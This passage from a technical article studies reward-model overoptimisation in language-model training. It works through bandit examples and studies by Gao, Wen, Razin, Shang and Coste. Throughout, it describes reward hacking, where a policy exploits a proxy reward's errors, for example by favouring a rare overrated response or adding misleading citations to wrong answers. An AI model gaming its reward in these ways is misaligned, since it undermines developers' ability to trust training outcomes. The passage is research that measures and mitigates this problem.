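| Exact optimum | 1.493 | 1.086 |
| Practical optimiser | 0.996 | 0.793 |

The total loss, from the top left to the bottom right, is 0.70. With the exact optimiser, the reward model's error accounts for 0.41, and switching to the weak optimiser adds 0.29. If the optimiser is switched first, the weak optimiser accounts for 0.50 and the reward model's error adds 0.20. Each error's share depends on the order because a policy that hardly moves is less exposed to mistakes in the reward model. An experimenter should therefore report all four values rather than a single percentage for each cause.

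A weak optimiser can even reach a higher true value than an exact one. In the kettle question with reply A removed, maximising the proxy reward exactly lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0, but an optimiser that goes only halfway lowers it to 0.25. Without the run on r*, the weaker optimiser would look like the better one.

Published bandit experiments don't always make this separation. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* solved its training problems approximately, with 20 optimiser steps per iteration online and 1,000 steps offline, so its regret figures may include some optimiser error.

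For a language model, the experimenter can estimate the exact optimum by sampling replies from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). This works poorly if the best replies are rare. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A once in 10,000 replies, and the exact optimum for r* at β = 0.1 has a true value of 1.87. But about 90% of samples of 1,000 replies would contain no A and give an estimate close to 1.

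Best-of-n sampling is another substitute, because it involves no gradient training that could fail. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest possible win-rate at each KL divergence and finds that best-of-n sampling nearly reaches it. Without ties, best-of-4 sampling wins 80% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and no policy at that divergence can win more than about 80.4%. However, a policy with a slightly lower win-rate could still have a higher true value.

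Zhang and Ranganath ran most of this comparison on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using two dialogue datasets. They used a trained judge model as the oracle, both to relabel the training pairs and later to determine the win-rates. The reward model matched about 82% of the oracle's labels. Reinforcement learning on this reward model produced a win-rate well below the one they had calculated for the exact optimum.

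Training directly on the oracle lowered the win-rate against the original model. On the OpenAssistant dataset with β = 0.1, the win-rate fell from 66.7% to 53.7%, and it also fell at the other three values of β. If errors in the reward model had caused the shortfall, training on the oracle should have reduced it, so this result suggests that the optimiser was responsible for much of the shortfall.

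Besides changing the reward's accuracy, however, the swap made the training signal noisier, because the oracle compared each reply with one randomly drawn reply from the original model, while the reward model scored each reply on its own. In a fairer comparison, where both used a random opponent and the policy was trained on the plain win probability, the oracle did better in four of eight settings and worse in the other four. Across all the reinforcement learning runs, win-rate was closely related to how low the training loss had fallen, but not to whether the reward came from the oracle or a learned model.

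## Why an accurate reward model can produce a poor policy

Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes and still produce very different policies. In the four-reply world, A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose one reward model ranks the replies D, A, B, C and another ranks them A, D, C, B, and each assigns scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the top of its ranking to the bottom. Both order three of the six pairs correctly, but the first misorders the three pairs that include D, while the second misorders the three that don't include A.

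The policies below are the exact optima for each model, starting from the uniform reference policy with β = 1.

| | DABC model | ADCB model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hidden reward | 50% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| True value | −0.083 | 1.083 |
| Normalised Drop Ratio | −0.587 | 0.587 |
| True value if the policy always gives the top-scored reply | −1 | 2 |

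Training on the DABC model produces a policy worse than the reference policy, which has a true value of 0.5. Training on the ADCB model gives more than half the gain that training on r* would. The other four rankings that get exactly three pairs right produce policies between these two extremes, with true values between 0.38 and 0.62.

A reward model with higher accuracy can still produce a poor policy. The ADCB model orders 50% of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. The model that only swaps A and B orders 83% correctly, but its policy's true value is 1.086, only 0.003 above the ADCB policy's. If both policies always give their top-scored reply, the ADCB policy gets a true reward of 2 and the more accurate model's policy gets 1.

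### When the errors are pure noise

Accuracy does determine the outcome if a reward model's errors are independent of the hidden reward and of each other. Suppose the hidden rewards of the replies to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance σ_r², and the proxy reward is

r = r* + z,

where z is independent normal noise with variance σ_z². If a reply's proxy reward is c points above average, its hidden reward is on average d × c points above average, where

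d = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_z²).

So d is the expected share of a proxy gain that is real. The rest comes from noise, because picking replies with high scores also favours replies whose noise happened to raise their score. This effect is called *regressional Goodhart*. The name combines regression to the mean with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

The same two variances fix the accuracy. Take two independent replies. Divide the difference in their hidden rewards by its standard deviation to get u, and do the same with the difference in their noise to get v. Since u and v are independent standard normal variables, the point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The hidden reward prefers the first reply when u > 0, and the proxy prefers it when σ_r u + σ_z v > 0. The boundaries of these two half-planes cross at an angle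 θ = arctan(σ_z/σ_r), so the two rewards disagree in two wedges of angle θ out of a full circle of 2π. Accuracy is therefore 1 − θ/π. Since cos θ = √d, this equals

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. The formula above is that integral in closed form.

| Accuracy on the hidden reward | Share of the proxy gain that is real, d | Normalised Drop Ratio for best-of-n, √d |
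|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is higher than d because noise spreads out the proxy scores. This gives best-of-n sampling a larger proxy gain, which partly makes up for the smaller share of that gain that is real. If e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, sampling with r* raises true reward by e_n σ_r. Sampling with the proxy raises proxy reward by e_n √(σ_r² + σ_z²), of which e_n σ_r √d is real. The ratio of this real gain to the gain from r* is √d for every n.

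When training uses a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy raises the average proxy reward by (σ_r² + σ_z²)/β and the average true reward by σ_r²/β. Training on r* with the same β raises the true reward by the same amount, so the Normalised Drop Ratio is 1 however noisy the reward model is. The noise instead increases the KL divergence, which is 1/d times as large for the policy trained on the proxy as for the one trained on r*. At equal KL divergence, the Normalised Drop Ratio is √d again.

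If all errors were of this kind, two reward models with the same accuracy would always produce equally good policies. The DABC and ADCB models have the same accuracy but produce policies of different quality, because their errors affect particular replies and optimisation increases the share of whichever replies the errors favour.

### Errors that the test data rarely contain

A mistake about a rare reply barely lowers accuracy. Suppose the reference policy produces D once in 1,000 replies and splits the rest evenly among A, B and C. A reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 3. Its accuracy is 99.7% on pairs of different replies from the reference policy. A policy that fully maximises the score always produces D, so its regret is 3, the worst possible.

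A KL penalty protects the policy only if the penalty is strong. The optimal policy gives D about 0.5% of the time at β = 1, 14% at β = 0.25, and 98.5% at β = 0.1.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the data distribution is fixed and gives every possibility some probability, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that if a developer fixes the error level first, a reward model can meet that level on some realistic data distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar failures can occur even when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. In the example, the reward model scores 99.7% only because D is rare in the test, and it would score 50% if all four replies were equally common.

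*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports such failures in simulated benchmark tasks. Rewards learned from preferences had very low error on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them earned little true reward. The learned rewards relied on features that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data, and optimisation then led the policies into situations those data didn't cover. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the task all made the problem worse. In the earlier example with the misleading citations, a policy can similarly raise its score by adding citations to wrong answers.

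### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues' flipped-label experiment provides one estimate of how well accuracy predicts policy quality in practice. All ten reward models started from the same language model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, and trained on the same pool of about 112,000 comparisons. The researchers optimised a policy against every reward model, both by PPO and by best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280. Pairing each gold model with its nine proxies gives 90 pairs. The prompts came from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models.

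| Accuracy against Normalised Drop Ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if it always produced the second best. Choosing one of the nine proxies at random would give about 0.31. Accuracy was a useful guide, but it often failed to identify the proxy that produced the best policy. It was less useful for PPO than for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues attribute this to best-of-n being more local and stable.

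The 90 pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from ten reward models and ten policies per method. They still allow a test of whether accuracy determines the outcome, because swapping which of two models is the gold model leaves accuracy unchanged. If accuracy did determine the outcome, the two Normalised Drop Ratios would also match. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the ratios, and the PPO results included more extreme values.

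Compared with the normal-noise curve, the best-of-n results also had outliers that independent noise can't explain. Stronger selection hardly ever reduced the gold reward when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. But when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold reward eventually declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Although the labels were flipped at random, the resulting reward models' errors were evidently not random across responses.

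In additional PPO runs with different KL penalties, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 with no penalty to 0.669 with a weight of 0.05, then fell to 0.627 with 0.1. A moderate penalty may make PPO more predictable by keeping the policy near its starting point. However, the main experiment also had no penalty and produced a correlation of 0.610, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 0.484. Differences of about 0.1 between these correlations may mean little.

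Scoring more responses to each prompt made accuracy slightly more informative. With two responses per prompt, its Spearman correlations were 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five responses and all ten pairs among them, they were 0.656 and 0.671. The best other ranking measure reached 0.677 and 0.688. Calibration error was barely informative, at 0.173 and 0.063.

Part of this improvement comes from having more data. When the researchers held the total number of responses constant, adding responses per prompt usually worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons and simulated annotators whose errors followed a Bradley-Terry model. Extra responses per prompt helped with best-of-n, but the benefit faded quickly, and there was no significant advantage with PPO. Comparisons in a synthetic experiment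 need no human labeling, so it makes sense to score many responses per prompt.

The choice of prompts also mattered. For best-of-n sampling, the outcome on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.288 with accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and outcome on mathematics prompts was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

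### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy counts only the order of the scores, but most policy training also depends on how far apart they are. PPO and similar *policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy in small steps. In the simplest case, each reply has its own adjustable number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Training then raises reply y's number at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

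where π(y) is the reply's current probability and V is the policy's current average proxy reward. If all the replies that the policy usually gives have scores close to V, hardly anything changes.

Suppose the starting policy gives B and C 49.5% of the time each, and A and D 0.5% each. Two reward models, here called flat and sharp, score the replies as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy on the hidden reward |
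|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 100% |
| Sharp model | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 | 67% |

Both reward models use the full range from −1 to 1. At the start of training, the sharp model raises the true value almost 190 times as fast as the flat one, because it clearly separates the two replies the policy actually gives. If training continues long enough with no KL penalty, the flat model is better, because its policy ends up giving A, worth 2, while the sharp model's policy ends up giving B, worth 1.

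Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy improves slowly when *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses, is low. As the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether proxy or hidden, grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small at the start, but the gradient could still have grown quickly afterward. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

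The bound is a minimum, and the actual delay can be much longer. In the example, the variance is about 0.99 for the sharp model and 0.01 for the flat one, so the bound is only 4.6 times as high for the flat model.

Two further theorems cover policies in which every response has its own adjustable parameter. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. For some pairs of reward models, the starting policy determines which one leads to faster progress, because each model distinguishes between responses that only one of the policies is likely to give. A leaderboard that ignores the policy therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

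Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on mixtures of response pairs from the starting policy (on-policy) and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset (off-policy), all labelled by ArmoRM. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that ranks responses in the same order but gives them closer scores. They normalised all the rewards to the same scale, so differences in variance reflect how well each model separates the policy's responses.

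| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

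Training on the flattened copy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned models raised the gold reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gold reward under learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. Training on the accurate rewards also typically reached a given gold reward with less change to the policy, as measured by KL divergence.

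After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with on-policy accuracy and −0.54 with off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. These figures come from only six reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to increase gold reward, so they show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how common it is. The researchers also note that the relationship between accuracy and reward increase depends on which reward models a study includes.

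They then trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward. High variance speeds up learning of the proxy reward, whether or not that improves the gold reward.

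Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. With the flat model, it would pick A whenever A appeared in the sample. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in the flipped-label experiment.

### Errors that help

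An inaccurate reward can make a policy learn faster than an accurate one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a one-context bandit with five responses. The best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In one version, the starting policy gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%.

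At the start of training on the true reward, the policy's average reward is 0, so the rate formula gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best response's probability falls at first. The policy comes to give the mediocre response almost every time. The average reward is then close to that response's reward, so the gradient is almost zero and the policy learns slowly.

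If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, it correctly orders only four of the seven pairs with different true rewards and ties the other three. But only the best response scores above the policy's average proxy reward of −0.9, so its probability rises from the start. In the experiments, the policy trained on this wrong reward moved directly to the best response, while the policy trained on the true reward stalled. The stall lasted longer when the best response started out rarer.

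Reward variance at the start is a misleading guide to training speed here. It is higher under the true reward (0.82) than under the flawed one (0.19), yet training on the true reward is slower because the variance later collapses, after the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues use the same analysis to sort errors into three groups, according to their effect on how fast the true reward rises:

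- *Harmful errors* give a bad response a high score. A moderately high score is enough to do damage if the response is common, because the policy can stall on it for a while even if a better response scores higher.
- *Benign errors* make little difference. They include wrong scores that are still below the policy's starting average, unless the response is the best one, and wrong scores for responses the policy almost never gives.
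- *Beneficial errors* give a low score to a mediocre response that is more common than the best one.

These labels depend on the starting policy and on how long training runs. In the example where D appears once in 1,000 replies, overrating D seems benign early in training but ruins the policy under strong optimisation. The formal guarantee for rare responses covers only those whose starting probability is below a limit, and that limit shrinks exponentially with training time. If the features have unit length, the score is wrong by 2, and training runs for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is about one in two million for a guarantee that the policy stays within one percentage point (in total variation distance) of where it would otherwise be.

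In the theorem on beneficial errors, the extra training time needed under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough, but the guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows slowly. It scales as the best response's starting probability to the power −1/13, so each tenfold drop in that probability raises the ratio by about 19%. The theorem also assumes that the responses have unrelated features. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, moving towards the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one.

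The researchers looked for the same stalling in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using instructions that a program can check. Each prompt carried two instructions, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one. In the same setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught the policy both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

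### Thirteen public reward models

In a larger test of accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model and running each combination three times. The reward models' accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs ranged from 77.8% to 86.4%. The correlations below come from the published results for each reward model.

| Language model | Spearman correlation of accuracy with gain in gold reward | Largest gain | Gain from the most accurate reward model | Gain from internlm2-1.8b |
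|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.220 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.457 | 0.376 | −1.945 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 2.257 | 2.187 | −0.969 |

The last column shows how strongly the result can depend on the policy. The reward model internlm2-1.8b had an accuracy of 82.8%, close to the middle of the 13 reward models. It was the best of them for OLMo and the worst for the other three language models. When a GPT model compared responses from the 1B Llama model before and after training with this reward model, the trained version won only 0.9% of the time.

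Choosing the most accurate reward model was not disastrous for any of the four. It cost between 3% and 26% of the largest gain.

To apply the theory, Shang and colleagues proposed a *harm-aware accuracy*, which ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average proxy reward for that prompt. This raised the correlation to about 0.3 for the 3B Llama model and about 0.4 for the 1B one, but had little effect for the other two models. Giving less weight to pairs with improbable responses did not consistently help. The researchers conclude that evaluating reward models reliably remains an unsolved problem and suggest that rankings alone may carry too little information about the true reward.

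With only 13 reward models, all these correlations are imprecise. If accuracy and gains were unrelated, the correlations would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29. None of the four values for ordinary accuracy is clearly different from zero, and the harm-aware version's improvement is similar in size to this chance variation.

### Why the two sets of correlations differ

Wen and colleagues found correlations of 0.610 and 0.753, but the correlations for the 13 public models average close to zero. No experiment has isolated the cause of this difference, so the explanations here are inferences from the two designs.

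The narrow range of accuracies is one likely reason. Under the normal-noise model, accuracies of 77.8% and 86.4% correspond to best-of-n Normalised Drop Ratios of 0.77 and 0.91. Differences in reward variance, or a few badly overrated responses, could easily outweigh a gap that small. Wen and colleagues deliberately gave their models a wider range of accuracies by flipping different shares of the labels. When they instead trained reward models on increasingly large portions of the same data, the correlation was much lower. They suggest this was because those models had such similar accuracies.

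The narrow range of accuracies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On RewardBench2, a harder public test set, the accuracies of Shang and colleagues' 13 models run from about 39% to 74%, but they predicted the gains even less well. However, RewardBench2's prompts differ from the ones used in training, which also weakens the prediction.

The source of the errors probably matters as well. Randomly flipped labels mostly cause the same kind of damage in different amounts, so a model trained on more flipped labels tends to be worse in every respect. Public reward models come from developers who use different training data and methods, so each model may overrate different responses. Differences in size or architecture alone seem to matter less. Wen and colleagues built reward models from language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained them all on the same data. Accuracy was a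 much better guide to policy quality among these models than among those trained on growing portions of the data.

The optimisers differed too. Best-of-1,280 sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, and it applies strong selection pressure. Shang and colleagues used a policy-gradient method with a low learning rate, a small KL penalty and two passes through the prompts, so their results partly measure how quickly a policy learns from each reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Wen and colleagues' PPO runs also used policy gradients and still gave a correlation of 0.610.

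An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by training flipped-label reward models with accuracies between 78% and 86%, then repeating the 13-model experiment with them. A correlation near zero would suggest that the narrow range or the optimiser was responsible, while a high one would suggest the cause was the kinds of error that public reward models make. The same test would be cleaner in the four-reply world, where the experimenter can list every ranking with a given accuracy and compute its policy exactly.

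## How the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger

Training a policy against a reward model can raise its true reward at first, then lower it sharply as optimisation gets stronger. An experimenter can find where the decline begins by training against the same reward model at increasing strengths and measuring the true reward each time.

### A rare response that takes over

Take a bandit with one context and four responses.

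| Response | Reference probability | Hidden reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.333 | −1 | −1 |
| E | 0.001 | −5 | 4 |

The reward model gives A, B and C their true rewards, but it ranks E first, although E is by far the worst. As with the overrated reply D in the previous section, the mistake is too rare to lower accuracy much, and accuracy is still 99.7% on pairs of different responses from the reference policy.

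The next table uses the exp(r/β) formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so a larger 1/β means stronger optimisation of the proxy.

| 1/β | Probability of E | KL divergence | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 17.5% | 1.14 | 1.32 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 3.17 | 2.46 | −2.15 |

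The true value rises at first because training moves probability from B and C to A. But E is 0.003 × exp(3/β) times as likely as A, and this ratio grows about 4.5-fold each time 1/β increases by 0.5. The true value peaks at 0.38 when 1/β is about 0.86 and E still makes up only 2.4% of responses. The proxy value keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect that the peak has passed.

E's incorrect proxy reward causes all of the damage. If it were corrected to −5, the true value at 1/β = 2 would be 0.85. Similarly, in tasks with many steps, correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore good behaviour (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*).

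Besides rising and then falling, the true reward can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The bandit produces all of these patterns if we change E's proxy reward and reference probability and split the remaining probability equally among A, B and C.

| Reference probability of E | Proxy reward of E | True value as 1/β increases |
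|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | Rises steadily towards 1 |
| 10% | 4 | Falls from the start |
| 50% | 0.5 | Falls slightly, then rises towards 1 |

When E's proxy reward is 4, the true value falls from the start if E makes up more than one in 30 of the reference policy's responses. Below that share, the gain from A outweighs the loss from E at first. An experimenter who tests only one strength of optimisation can't tell these four cases apart.

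### Gao's gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of curve in language models. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses deterministically, and kept a tenth for validation. They had also tried sampling the labels at random according to the scores, but the results were noisier.

The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model. This size gap represents the difference between a reward model and human judgement, which is presumably more complex than any model fitted to it. The researchers also trained two even smaller proxies, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance.

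Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, usually with no KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

To compare scores from different models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. Because deterministic labels don't set the scale of the proxy scores, Gao and colleagues also multiplied each proxy's scores by the number that made them best predict the gold model's win probabilities on validation pairs. They made these corrections after the experiments. Best-of-n choices were unaffected, and any effect on PPO was probably small.

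A gold model makes it practical to grade huge numbers of responses, but doing so still takes compute. In a later study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

Both studies saved work by reusing responses. To estimate the result of best-of-n sampling from N responses, they sorted the responses from lowest to highest proxy score. The response in position i is the winner in a fraction

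C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

of all groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average gold score with these fractions as weights. With N = 4 and n = 2, for example, the top response gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3, the next 1/6 and the last 0. One set of responses therefore gives an estimate for every n up to N, without drawing new samples for each.

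The smooth curves in these studies are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also give results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55 and so counts as an improvement on the sponge in the experiment, although most people would probably disagree.

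### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. They fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted coefficients with different values for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner.

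To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative α − 2βd to zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a peak gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score is βd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1 for both methods, while β is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
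|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gold score returns to zero | 25 | 148 |

If the formulas hold that far past the peak, best-of-n loses its entire gain in true reward at four times the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times, whatever the coefficients. A developer can therefore overshoot the peak by a larger factor with reinforcement learning before the policy becomes worse than the one it started from.

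For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats on the proxy. Without ties, u is uniformly distributed under the reference policy, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this second density. The average of log u is −1/n, so

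KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Since the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching high values requires a very large n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the lower KL values and compared it with the higher ones, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula predicted the higher-KL data much less well.

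The best-of-n curve starts with a nearly straight climb because, if rewards are normally distributed, the expected gain is roughly proportional to d. When N is large, the expected best of N draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n sampling, and d is close to √(log N). The exact gains for 10, 100 and 1,000 draws are 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations, or 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33 per unit of d.

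Independent normal noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly but never fall, so it can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation moves the policy to responses unlike the training data, where the proxy no longer tracks the gold score. Response E is a minimal example of this.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

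Two methods can have very different effects on the hidden reward at the same KL divergence. In the bandit with response E, best-of-10 sampling selects A 97% of the time and E 1% of the time, for a true value of 0.92. Its KL divergence is 1.0 nats, lower than the formula's 1.4 because identical responses tie. The policy that maximises the proxy reward at 1.14 nats has a true value of −0.26.

Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the order of the scores. It would treat E the same way if E's proxy score were 1.1 instead of 4, while the penalised optimum gives E more probability as its score increases. But the true value of best-of-n still falls as n grows, to 0.43 at n = 100 and −2.79 at n = 1,000.

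In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score's initial rise and later fall both took far more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method but not for comparing methods.

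KL divergence can also be hard to measure for a trained language model. The obvious estimate is the average, over sampled responses, of the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting policy's, but this is noisy and can be negative, although KL divergence can't. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative but is accurate only when the policy has changed little. In the bandit, it gives 0.088 at 1/β = 0.5, where the real value is 0.085, but 10.1 at 1/β = 2, where the real value is 3.17. If they applied it to whole responses, their reported values of up to 150 nats correspond to real values of at most √(2 × 150), or about 17 nats.

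*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against saved KL values for policies and reward models of several sizes. The paper warns against reading these plots as a fitted scaling law, because some of the saved KL values are negative and how they were processed could not be fully reconstructed.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β decreased as the proxies grew. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

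More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. This comparison involved only two policies, so it can't rule out a trend over a wider range of sizes.

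The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there. It only kept the policy from moving as far, which had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data produced it, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues later trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, but some with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this doesn't refute the broader pattern, but it does mean that validation loss can't identify the most robust of several similar proxies.

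### Ensembles

Random differences between proxies can be useful if the experimenter combines several of them. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five on the same data and tried three ways to combine their scores for each response:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

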